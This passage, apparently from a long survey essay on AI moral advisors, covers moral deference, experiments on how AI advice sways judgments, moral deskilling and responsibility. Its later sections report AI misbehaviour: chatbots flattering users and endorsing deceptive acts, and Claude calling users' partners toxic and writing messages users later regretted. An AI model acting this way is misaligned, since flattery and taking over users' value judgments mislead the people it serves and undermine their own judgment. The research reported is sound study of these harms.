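Tests like this can reveal errors even when nobody knows the right answers. If each dilemma has one right answer, a model that gives opposite recommendations in the two orders must be wrong in one of them. A model that switches in 22% of cases is therefore wrong at least 11% of the time, averaged over both orders. But the test sets no upper limit on error, because an advisor that told everyone to eat whatever they liked would be perfectly consistent and might be wrong every time. The lower limit is also uncertain,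 because Tennant and colleagues chose dilemmas on which reasonable people disagree, and in some of them both options may be acceptable.

*Artificial Persons* (2026) is more optimistic and holds that leading models already show considerable normative competence. It argues that if researchers can tell when a system is not acting for a given reason, they should also be able to tell when it is. This ability would be progress, because an advisor that responds to animal suffering is better than one that responds to the order of Eleanor's sentences. But researchers still wouldn't know whether the advisor gives suffering the right weight.

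### Being right without understanding

Hills's objection to moral deference holds even if the advisor is always right. Moral deference means accepting a moral judgment because of who or what gave it, without grasping the reasons for it. By deferring, Eleanor may come to know that eating meat is wrong, but she lacks moral understanding, which is a grasp of why it is wrong. For Hills, someone who understands can explain the verdict in their own words and reach the right verdict when the details change. Eleanor cannot tell whether the advice covers oysters, a deer killed by a car or meat grown from cells, so she has to go back and ask. Her belief is a case of epistemic dependence, because it rests on someone else's judgment, which she cannot check.

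People depend on others for most of their scientific beliefs, and few object. Landes and colleagues give the example of a physicist who tells us there are more than four phases of matter. Hills thinks morality is different because acting well includes acting for the right reasons. If eating meat is wrong because of what it does to animals, someone who turns down a burger only because an advisor said to does the right thing, but not for the reason that makes it right.

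Robert Howell's *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (2014) shifts the concern from reasons to character. Howell imagines an app that answers moral questions correctly. Needing the app may reveal an existing defect of character, since a compassionate person might have noticed the animals' suffering unprompted. Using it may leave that defect in place or create another, because the new belief may not connect with the user's feelings or other convictions. Eleanor, for example, might stop buying pork but remain unmoved by what happens to pigs.

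Defenders of deference reply that more is at stake than Eleanor's understanding and character. In *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), David Enoch argues that people who might wrong others ought to reduce that risk, and that deferring to a better judge is sometimes the best way to do so. Suppose Eleanor gets questions like this wrong four times in ten and her advisor only once in ten. If she relies on herself in order to develop her understanding, others, in this case the animals, bear the consequences of her extra mistakes. Enoch accepts that deference can deprive her of something valuable, but he denies that she may protect it by putting others at greater risk.

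Paulina Sliwa, in *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012), points out that people ask for moral advice all the time and that taking it is often fine. Someone who suspects that self-interest is distorting their judgment may show good character by asking a friend. Eleanor's case seems odder partly because thoughtful people disagree about meat, so it is hard to know whose word to take. Blanca Rodríguez-López and Jon Rueda extend the defence to machines in *Artificial moral experts* (2023). They reject the usual arguments that moral experts don't exist and hold that some AI assistants could qualify, which would give people good ethical reasons to consult them.

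Enoch's argument is persuasive when Eleanor has good grounds for thinking that the advisor judges better than she does. The problem of checking casts doubt on whether she has such grounds when the advisor is an AI, so the defence of deference cannot answer both objections by itself. Eleanor could also be cautious and give up meat while she thinks the matter over. That would protect the animals with little sacrifice on her part, and she would not have to believe anything on the advisor's word. Caution helps less when every option might seriously wrong someone, as when a nurse has to decide whether to report a colleague.

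### Do people weigh the reasons?

A chatbot can explain its verdicts, so Eleanor could ask why eating meat is wrong and judge the answer for herself. Landes and colleagues ran three experiments in Britain to test whether people take advice this way. They used everyday conflicts between self-interest and concern for others. In one such conflict, a person has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds it would fetch $300 online.

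In the first study, 189 people read advice on six such dilemmas. GPT-4o wrote all of it, but half the participants believed the author was a human with a doctorate in philosophy. Selfish advice made answers about 13 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than unselfish advice did. The supposed author made no significant difference, although people rated the philosopher as more reliable.

In the second study, 490 people tried out an advisor called AdviceAI, which then advised them on a dilemma they had already judged. Half of them got a version instructed to be useless. For example, it told one person whose teammates were idle to hold daily interpretive dance sessions. People rated this version far lower than the good one, but its later advice on the dilemma changed their answers about as much.

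These results could mean that people found the reasons in the advice convincing, or that they deferred to the advice because it looked sensible. In the third study, 663 people received selfish advice with good reasons, with no reasons, or with absurd ones, such as that laptops become sentient and would feel underappreciated at $200. The advice with no reasons, which came with a neutral restatement of the dilemma, moved people 6.9 points towards the selfish option. Advice with good reasons was not significantly more persuasive. Absurd reasons moved people 6.9 points the other way, though Landes and colleagues had not predicted this and treat it cautiously. They conclude that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and then defer to it.

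The experiment supports that conclusion less firmly than it may seem. Based on the published averages, good reasons moved people by roughly 10 points, compared with 7 for the bare recommendation, so the experiment may have missed a modest effect of reasons. The restatement also mentioned both prices, and an extra $100 is an obvious reason to sell online. The good reasons may have added little because people could supply them for themselves. Participants also did not have to explain the verdict or apply it to a new case, as Hills's account of understanding would require. The second and third studies used only two dilemmas, the third tested only self-interested advice, and all three relied on a version of GPT-4o from August 2024.

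Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) found similar results with a more extreme dilemma in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, published in its final version in 2026 as *Justification optional*. Their 1,269 participants read advice for or against pushing a stranger off a bridge to save five people. ChatGPT had written the advice in December 2022, but the researchers attributed it either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed "moral advisor". The table shows the percentage of participants who then judged it right to push.

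| Source and form of advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| Moral advisor, with argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, without argument | 78% | 19% |
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without argument | 77% | 23% |

The direction of the advice made a large difference, but removing the argument made no significant difference. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people welcome any way out of a painful choice and justify it afterwards. Those who followed the advice found the same text more plausible when they thought ChatGPT had written it, even though they gave ChatGPT less moral authority. Here too, people can easily supply the main argument themselves, since the dilemma itself sets five lives against one.

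Reasons did matter in a study by Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*. They gave 165 people in Russia moral dilemmas. One group answered alone, and another heard six actors on a video call give answers that most people would reject. Two more groups heard such answers in robotic-voice recordings presented as an AI. For one of these groups, the recordings included a sentence or two of justification. The supposed AI swayed people significantly more with reasons than without them, and about as much as the actors did. People who went along with the actors often wrote down a different answer in private, but those who heard the AI's reasons rarely did. The groups were small, and the paper's measure of conformity is hard to interpret because it takes its reference answers from the people who answered alone.

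This result may differ from the other two because the advice was of a different kind. Advice to sell a laptop for more money needs little defence, but a machine that recommends something most people find wrong seems faulty unless it gives reasons. Participants who heard only the verdicts called the AI a "soulless machine" or supposed that its developers had not finished training it. Reactions to the reasons varied. One participant began to see a case as ambiguous after the AI pointed out that everyone in it was in the same position. Another said that moral principles were "built into him", meaning the AI, and agreed that the AI knew more about morality than they themselves did.

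## Does relying on AI advice weaken moral skill and responsibility?

Someone who relies on an AI advisor for years may lose their skill at making moral judgments, or never develop it, because they get too little practice. Philosophers call this moral deskilling. Vallor raised the worry about the armed forces in *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013) and extended it to technology more widely in 2015. Later authors applied her argument to AI moral advisors.

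### Skill, practice and virtue

The idea of deskilling comes from the sociology of work. In 1974 Harry Braverman described how machine tools devalued machinists' skills and gave managers more control over the work. Vallor is more interested in the loss of skills that are valuable in themselves. People regret the decline of handicraft even when factories make goods of the same quality, because they think the human ability to make such things has value of its own. She thinks moral skills have this kind of value too, and far more of it than craft skills do.

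Her argument starts from Aristotle's account of virtue. A virtue such as honesty is a settled state of character that people acquire through practice. A child first tells the truth under an honest adult's guidance, then learns over the years whom to tell, when and how much. This takes practical wisdom, the practised ability to see what matters in a situation and act well on it. Virtue requires more than skill, since a person may know how to break bad news kindly but not bother, or do it only to be liked. But someone who means well and lacks skill will keep getting things wrong. If machines take over the situations in which people practise, people will not develop the skill, or the practical wisdom and virtue that depend on it, even if the machines decide better than people do.

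Vallor applies this to automated weapons. She assumes for the sake of argument that robots will one day choose targets more justly than soldiers. Armed forces often promise that a human will stay "on the loop", supervising the machine and able to veto its decisions. But the supervisor may have only a fraction of a second to decide, and may be watching dozens or hundreds of machines. The supervisor also needs expertise in the kind of decision being reviewed, which people gain by making many such decisions and having experts correct them. Once machines make the decisions, it is unclear where a supervisor would get this practice. Vallor doubts that textbooks or simulators could replace it.

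In 2015 she added examples from new media and social robots. Media habits that split attention may weaken the focus that moral perception needs, and robots that look after the old or sick may take away tasks through which people learn to care for others. She wrote that human beings would be diminished if they could not act justly or compassionately without a machine's help.

The problem of the unpractised supervisor also arises for moral advisors. Auxiliary designs rely on users to reject bad advice, but users who have stopped practising moral judgment are less able to do that. Over the years, the user's final decision could become a formality, and the auxiliary design would then work like an exhaustive one, with no change to the software.

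Vallor does not think moral deskilling is inevitable. She calls it an empirical question whether a given technology deskills people, and notes that computers freed many office workers from filing and copying to do more demanding work. Technology could also build moral skill, for example if AI pointed out morally important features of a battlefield to soldiers, or gave them feedback on how well their past decisions fit norms of courage and restraint. In *AI and the Automation of Wisdom* (2017), she went further and argued that the only acceptable use of AI is to support people's own moral and intellectual growth.

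### Character and institutions

In *Tools of war and virtue*, Hovd (2023) objects that Vallor's argument works only if military virtue is unlike any other. If courage in war is a form of ordinary courage, soldiers can develop it away from the battlefield. He discusses one of Vallor's own examples, Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot who landed between fleeing villagers and advancing American troops in 1968 to stop the massacre at My Lai. Hovd points out that Thompson grew up in a family that valued integrity and denounced the racism around them in Georgia, and that he had been active in the Boy Scouts and his church. Hovd adds that if only experience of war qualified people to judge how soldiers fight, civilian politicians could not oversee an army. Rebera and Wood (2025) also doubt that remote warfare makes the martial virtues obsolete, and cite the conduct of drone pilots in Ukraine.

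Hovd's objection is weaker for moral advisors than for automated weapons. An automated weapon takes over one kind of decision, so people can still practise moral skill in family life, school and church. People can consult a chatbot about decisions in all of these settings, so a heavy user may have few places left to build up the skill. But an advisor usually takes over less of each occasion than a weapon does. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to apologise still practises courage and tact by facing the other person and apologising, unless the chatbot writes the apology too.

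Hovd accepts the idea of deskilling but expects the damage to occur mainly in institutions. He compares it to a change in the rules of basketball, which can make a star player ordinary without reducing his abilities. New technology can similarly change what an institution can do until its members' judgment no longer fits their task. Drones let the United States carry out many more air strikes because they required less money and fewer trained crew and carried less political risk. The Obama administration defended the strikes by comparing them with attacks on enemy leaders in earlier wars. Hovd thinks this comparison left out the scale of the campaign and its effects on civilians living under constant surveillance. He therefore thinks military leaders are more likely to suffer deskilling than ordinary operators.

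A hospital that sent all its ethical questions to one AI advisor might run a similar risk. Even if each nurse still judged as well as before, colleagues could stop having the arguments that used to expose bad policies, and training individual nurses would not bring those arguments back.

### Authority and inspiration

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, share Vallor's concern about individuals and look for a design that avoids the problem. In their analogy, a friend can tell you that it is raining or point at the window and let you see for yourself. Similarly, an "authority machine" gives people advice to follow, while an "inspiration machine" helps them see the moral point themselves.

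Landes, Voinea and Uszkai class advisors that work from the user's own values as authority machines, along with exhaustive designs. Users of these advisors may feel that their moral work ended when they entered their values, and they would judge no better than before if the system stopped working. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai prefer Lara and Deckers's Socratic assistant. Volkman and Gabriels's debating mentors would have a similar purpose.

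Inspiration also makes the advisor's expertise less important. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai imagine a biologist whose colleague jokes, as he always does, that she has messed up her statistics. The joke makes her think back over her draft, and she finds a real mistake. She can learn from the joke because she can check the statistics herself. Similarly, someone who comes to see why a promise matters does not need to know whether the chatbot that raised the question is a moral expert.

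It is harder to get people to use a machine this way. A question such as "Are you sure you want the steak?" can work as an order. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai recognise that an inspiration machine must be credible enough for people to think about its output, but not so credible that they just accept it. This balance may be hard to strike, because people in experiments followed recommendations without reasons about as readily as those with reasons. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai also concede that developers usually build assistants to make life easier, while this one would make it harder. A user who tired of its questions could get a verdict from a general chatbot in seconds.

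### Who answers for the decision?

Suppose a nurse suspects that a colleague is drinking at work and asks a chatbot whether to report him. It advises her to wait. She waits, and he injures a patient.

The nurse is still answerable for waiting, because she decided to ask, described the situation, and could have rejected the advice. How much blame she deserves depends partly on whether she had good reason to trust it. If a pharmacist had told her the wrong dose, she would have a good excuse. She has less reason to trust a chatbot's moral verdict, because there is no agreed way to check it. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai also point out that people who defer cannot justify their actions to others, so the nurse could tell the patient's family what the chatbot advised but not why it was right to wait. They cite the philosopher Iskra Fileva, who argues that people owe it to their community to use their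 own moral judgment, and that those who only defer are free-riding on everyone else's.

Deskilling makes it harder to assign blame. Aristotle held people responsible for ignorance they bring on themselves, for instance by getting drunk. A nurse who let her judgment decline through years of relying on an AI advisor would be responsible in a similar way. She would have a better excuse if she had grown up with an advisor and never had the chance to develop her judgment, and some of the responsibility would then pass to the people who raised and trained her.

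A person who follows AI advice may feel excused for what she does even when the advice does not excuse her. The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term "moral disengagement" for the ways people avoid condemning themselves when they break their own standards. One way is to displace responsibility by treating their actions as an authority's decision. A chatbot makes this easy because a user who dislikes an answer can rephrase the question until they get one that permits what they want to do.

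*Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib et al., 2024) reports an experiment that is consistent with the worry that AI advice makes people feel less responsible. Participants could earn more money by lying. Advice that encouraged dishonesty made them lie more, but advice that encouraged honesty did not make them more honest. AI-written and human-written advice had much the same effect, so if participants wanted an excuse to lie, either kind of advice could provide it. But the experiment does not settle whether they felt less responsible, since they may have found it easier to follow advice that earned them more money.

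Mihaela Constantinescu and colleagues argue in *Blame It on the AI?* (2022) that the nurse could not blame the chatbot itself. They use Aristotle's work to set out four conditions for moral responsibility, which concern matters such as control over an act and knowledge of what one is doing. They conclude that artificial moral advisors do not meet these conditions, so users cannot pass their responsibility on to the machine. An advisor may even increase a user's responsibility by supplying relevant knowledge. If the chatbot had told the nurse about her legal duty to report, she could no longer plead ignorance of it.

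The chatbot's developers may also be at fault, for example if they knew it tended to reassure people who wanted to avoid a confrontation. This need not reduce the nurse's blame, since two people can each be fully responsible for the same harm. Responsibility is also easier to assign in her case than in that of autonomous weapons, where Sparrow and others have asked whether anyone can properly be held to account. A person decides whether to act on a chatbot's advice, but there may be no human decision to point to when a weapon selects its own target.

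### Evidence from research and real conversations

Researchers have little direct evidence that AI weakens moral skill. Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026), in *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, gathered 937 papers, of which 584 were empirical. Only 21 of the empirical papers were about AI, and these relied heavily on self-reports. The work they found on moral deskilling was mostly conceptual papers and narrative reviews. They were looking only for harmful effects, so they had no reason to leave out studies that found moral deskilling. But they ran their searches between July 2024 and August 2025, when few people had used chatbots for long enough to lose a skill.

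Usage data give a better picture of how often people hand moral judgments to AI. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic. To protect privacy, they had Claude models classify and summarise the conversations. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. They also looked for signs that this had happened, such as expressions of regret. The table gives both as shares of all conversations.

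| Kind of distortion | What creates the risk | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The AI confirms or supplies false beliefs | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgment | The user hands moral judgments to the AI | 0.01–0.1% | None detected |
| Action | The user hands over value-laden decisions or actions | 0.01–0.1% | 0.018% |

Conversations had severe potential for distorted value judgments when users systematically outsourced those judgments, for example by trusting only the AI's ethical guidance. Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations fit this description. Milder reliance was more common, especially on personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three distortions, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Software accounted for about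 40% of all conversations, which helps keep the overall rates low.

When people did hand over moral judgments, they usually asked for a verdict on someone they knew or on their own behaviour. Sharma and colleagues describe long conversations in which Claude called a user's partner toxic or manipulative and told the user to leave, which the user accepted with little argument. In other conversations, Claude wrote complete messages to partners and relatives, which users seem to have sent unchanged. These users gave up practice in finding the words as well as in judging. Some later regretted it, saying, in the researchers' paraphrases, that the message "wasn't me" or that the AI had made them do stupid things. This resembles what Bandura calls displacement of responsibility, although some also blamed themselves for ignoring their own intuition.

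The researchers found no case in this sample where a user's value judgments had actually become distorted. They warn that their method could easily miss such cases, because a user would have to recognise the harm and mention it in the same conversation. Deskilled people may be especially unlikely to do so. The philosopher Charles Ess makes a related point about *Brave New World*, whose characters do not mind being unfree because they have forgotten, or never learned, what autonomy was.

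A single chatbot transcript also cannot show whether anyone has lost a skill, because it records only what someone did with help on one occasion. People who ask Claude whether they are in the wrong may always have been unsure of their judgment, and may once have asked a friend instead. To detect a loss, researchers would have to compare what the same people can do without help before and after a period of reliance. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai cite a study that comes closer to this, in which Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot linked habitual GPS use to worse spatial memory when people had to find their own way.

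Sharma and colleagues also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, and found that disempowerment potential became more common. But they did not follow the same people over that period, and the change may partly reflect who chose to leave ratings.

Sharma and colleagues hold that losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see the world accurately, make their own value judgments or act on their values. Proof of deskilling would therefore not be enough to show disempowerment, since someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered in this sense. Vallor could reply that people need moral skills for all three purposes. They would still disagree about someone whose advisor always acted on her values. She would not be disempowered under Sharma and colleagues' definition, but she would have lost moral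 skills that Vallor thinks valuable in themselves.

The *TWCF Project Description*, an undated plan for research at the Australian National University, says the technology is too new and powerful to wait for a long-term study, and proposes philosophical analysis and social psychology experiments instead. Short experiments could at least test whether people who have received advice on one set of dilemmas reason worse about a new set on their own. Lyu and colleagues' follow-up test measured which moral theory people's answers favoured, not how well they reasoned.

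### Flattering chatbots

According to Vallor, people learn moral skills partly when others correct them. Chatbots often flatter instead, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Myra Cheng and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives, those who talked to a flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted that chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again.

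The experiments measured attitudes soon after a conversation, so they are not evidence of lasting deskilling, but they do suggest how it could happen. Someone who complains to a friend about a quarrel with a sister may hear that the sister has a point, and then has to work out whether that is true. A flattering chatbot spares the user this work and makes an apology less likely. However, the results for one model in Tennant and colleagues' tests show that chatbots need not flatter their users.

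Developers may have little incentive to remove it. In the rated conversations that Sharma and colleagues analysed, users gave a thumbs up more often than average when there was moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions. They did so less often than average when there were signs that their value judgments or actions had actually been distorted, probably because those signs often included regret. Companies use such ratings to train "preference models", which score possible answers during a chatbot's training. The researchers tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, using 360 artificial prompts that invited users' dependence. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change how often replies were disempowering.
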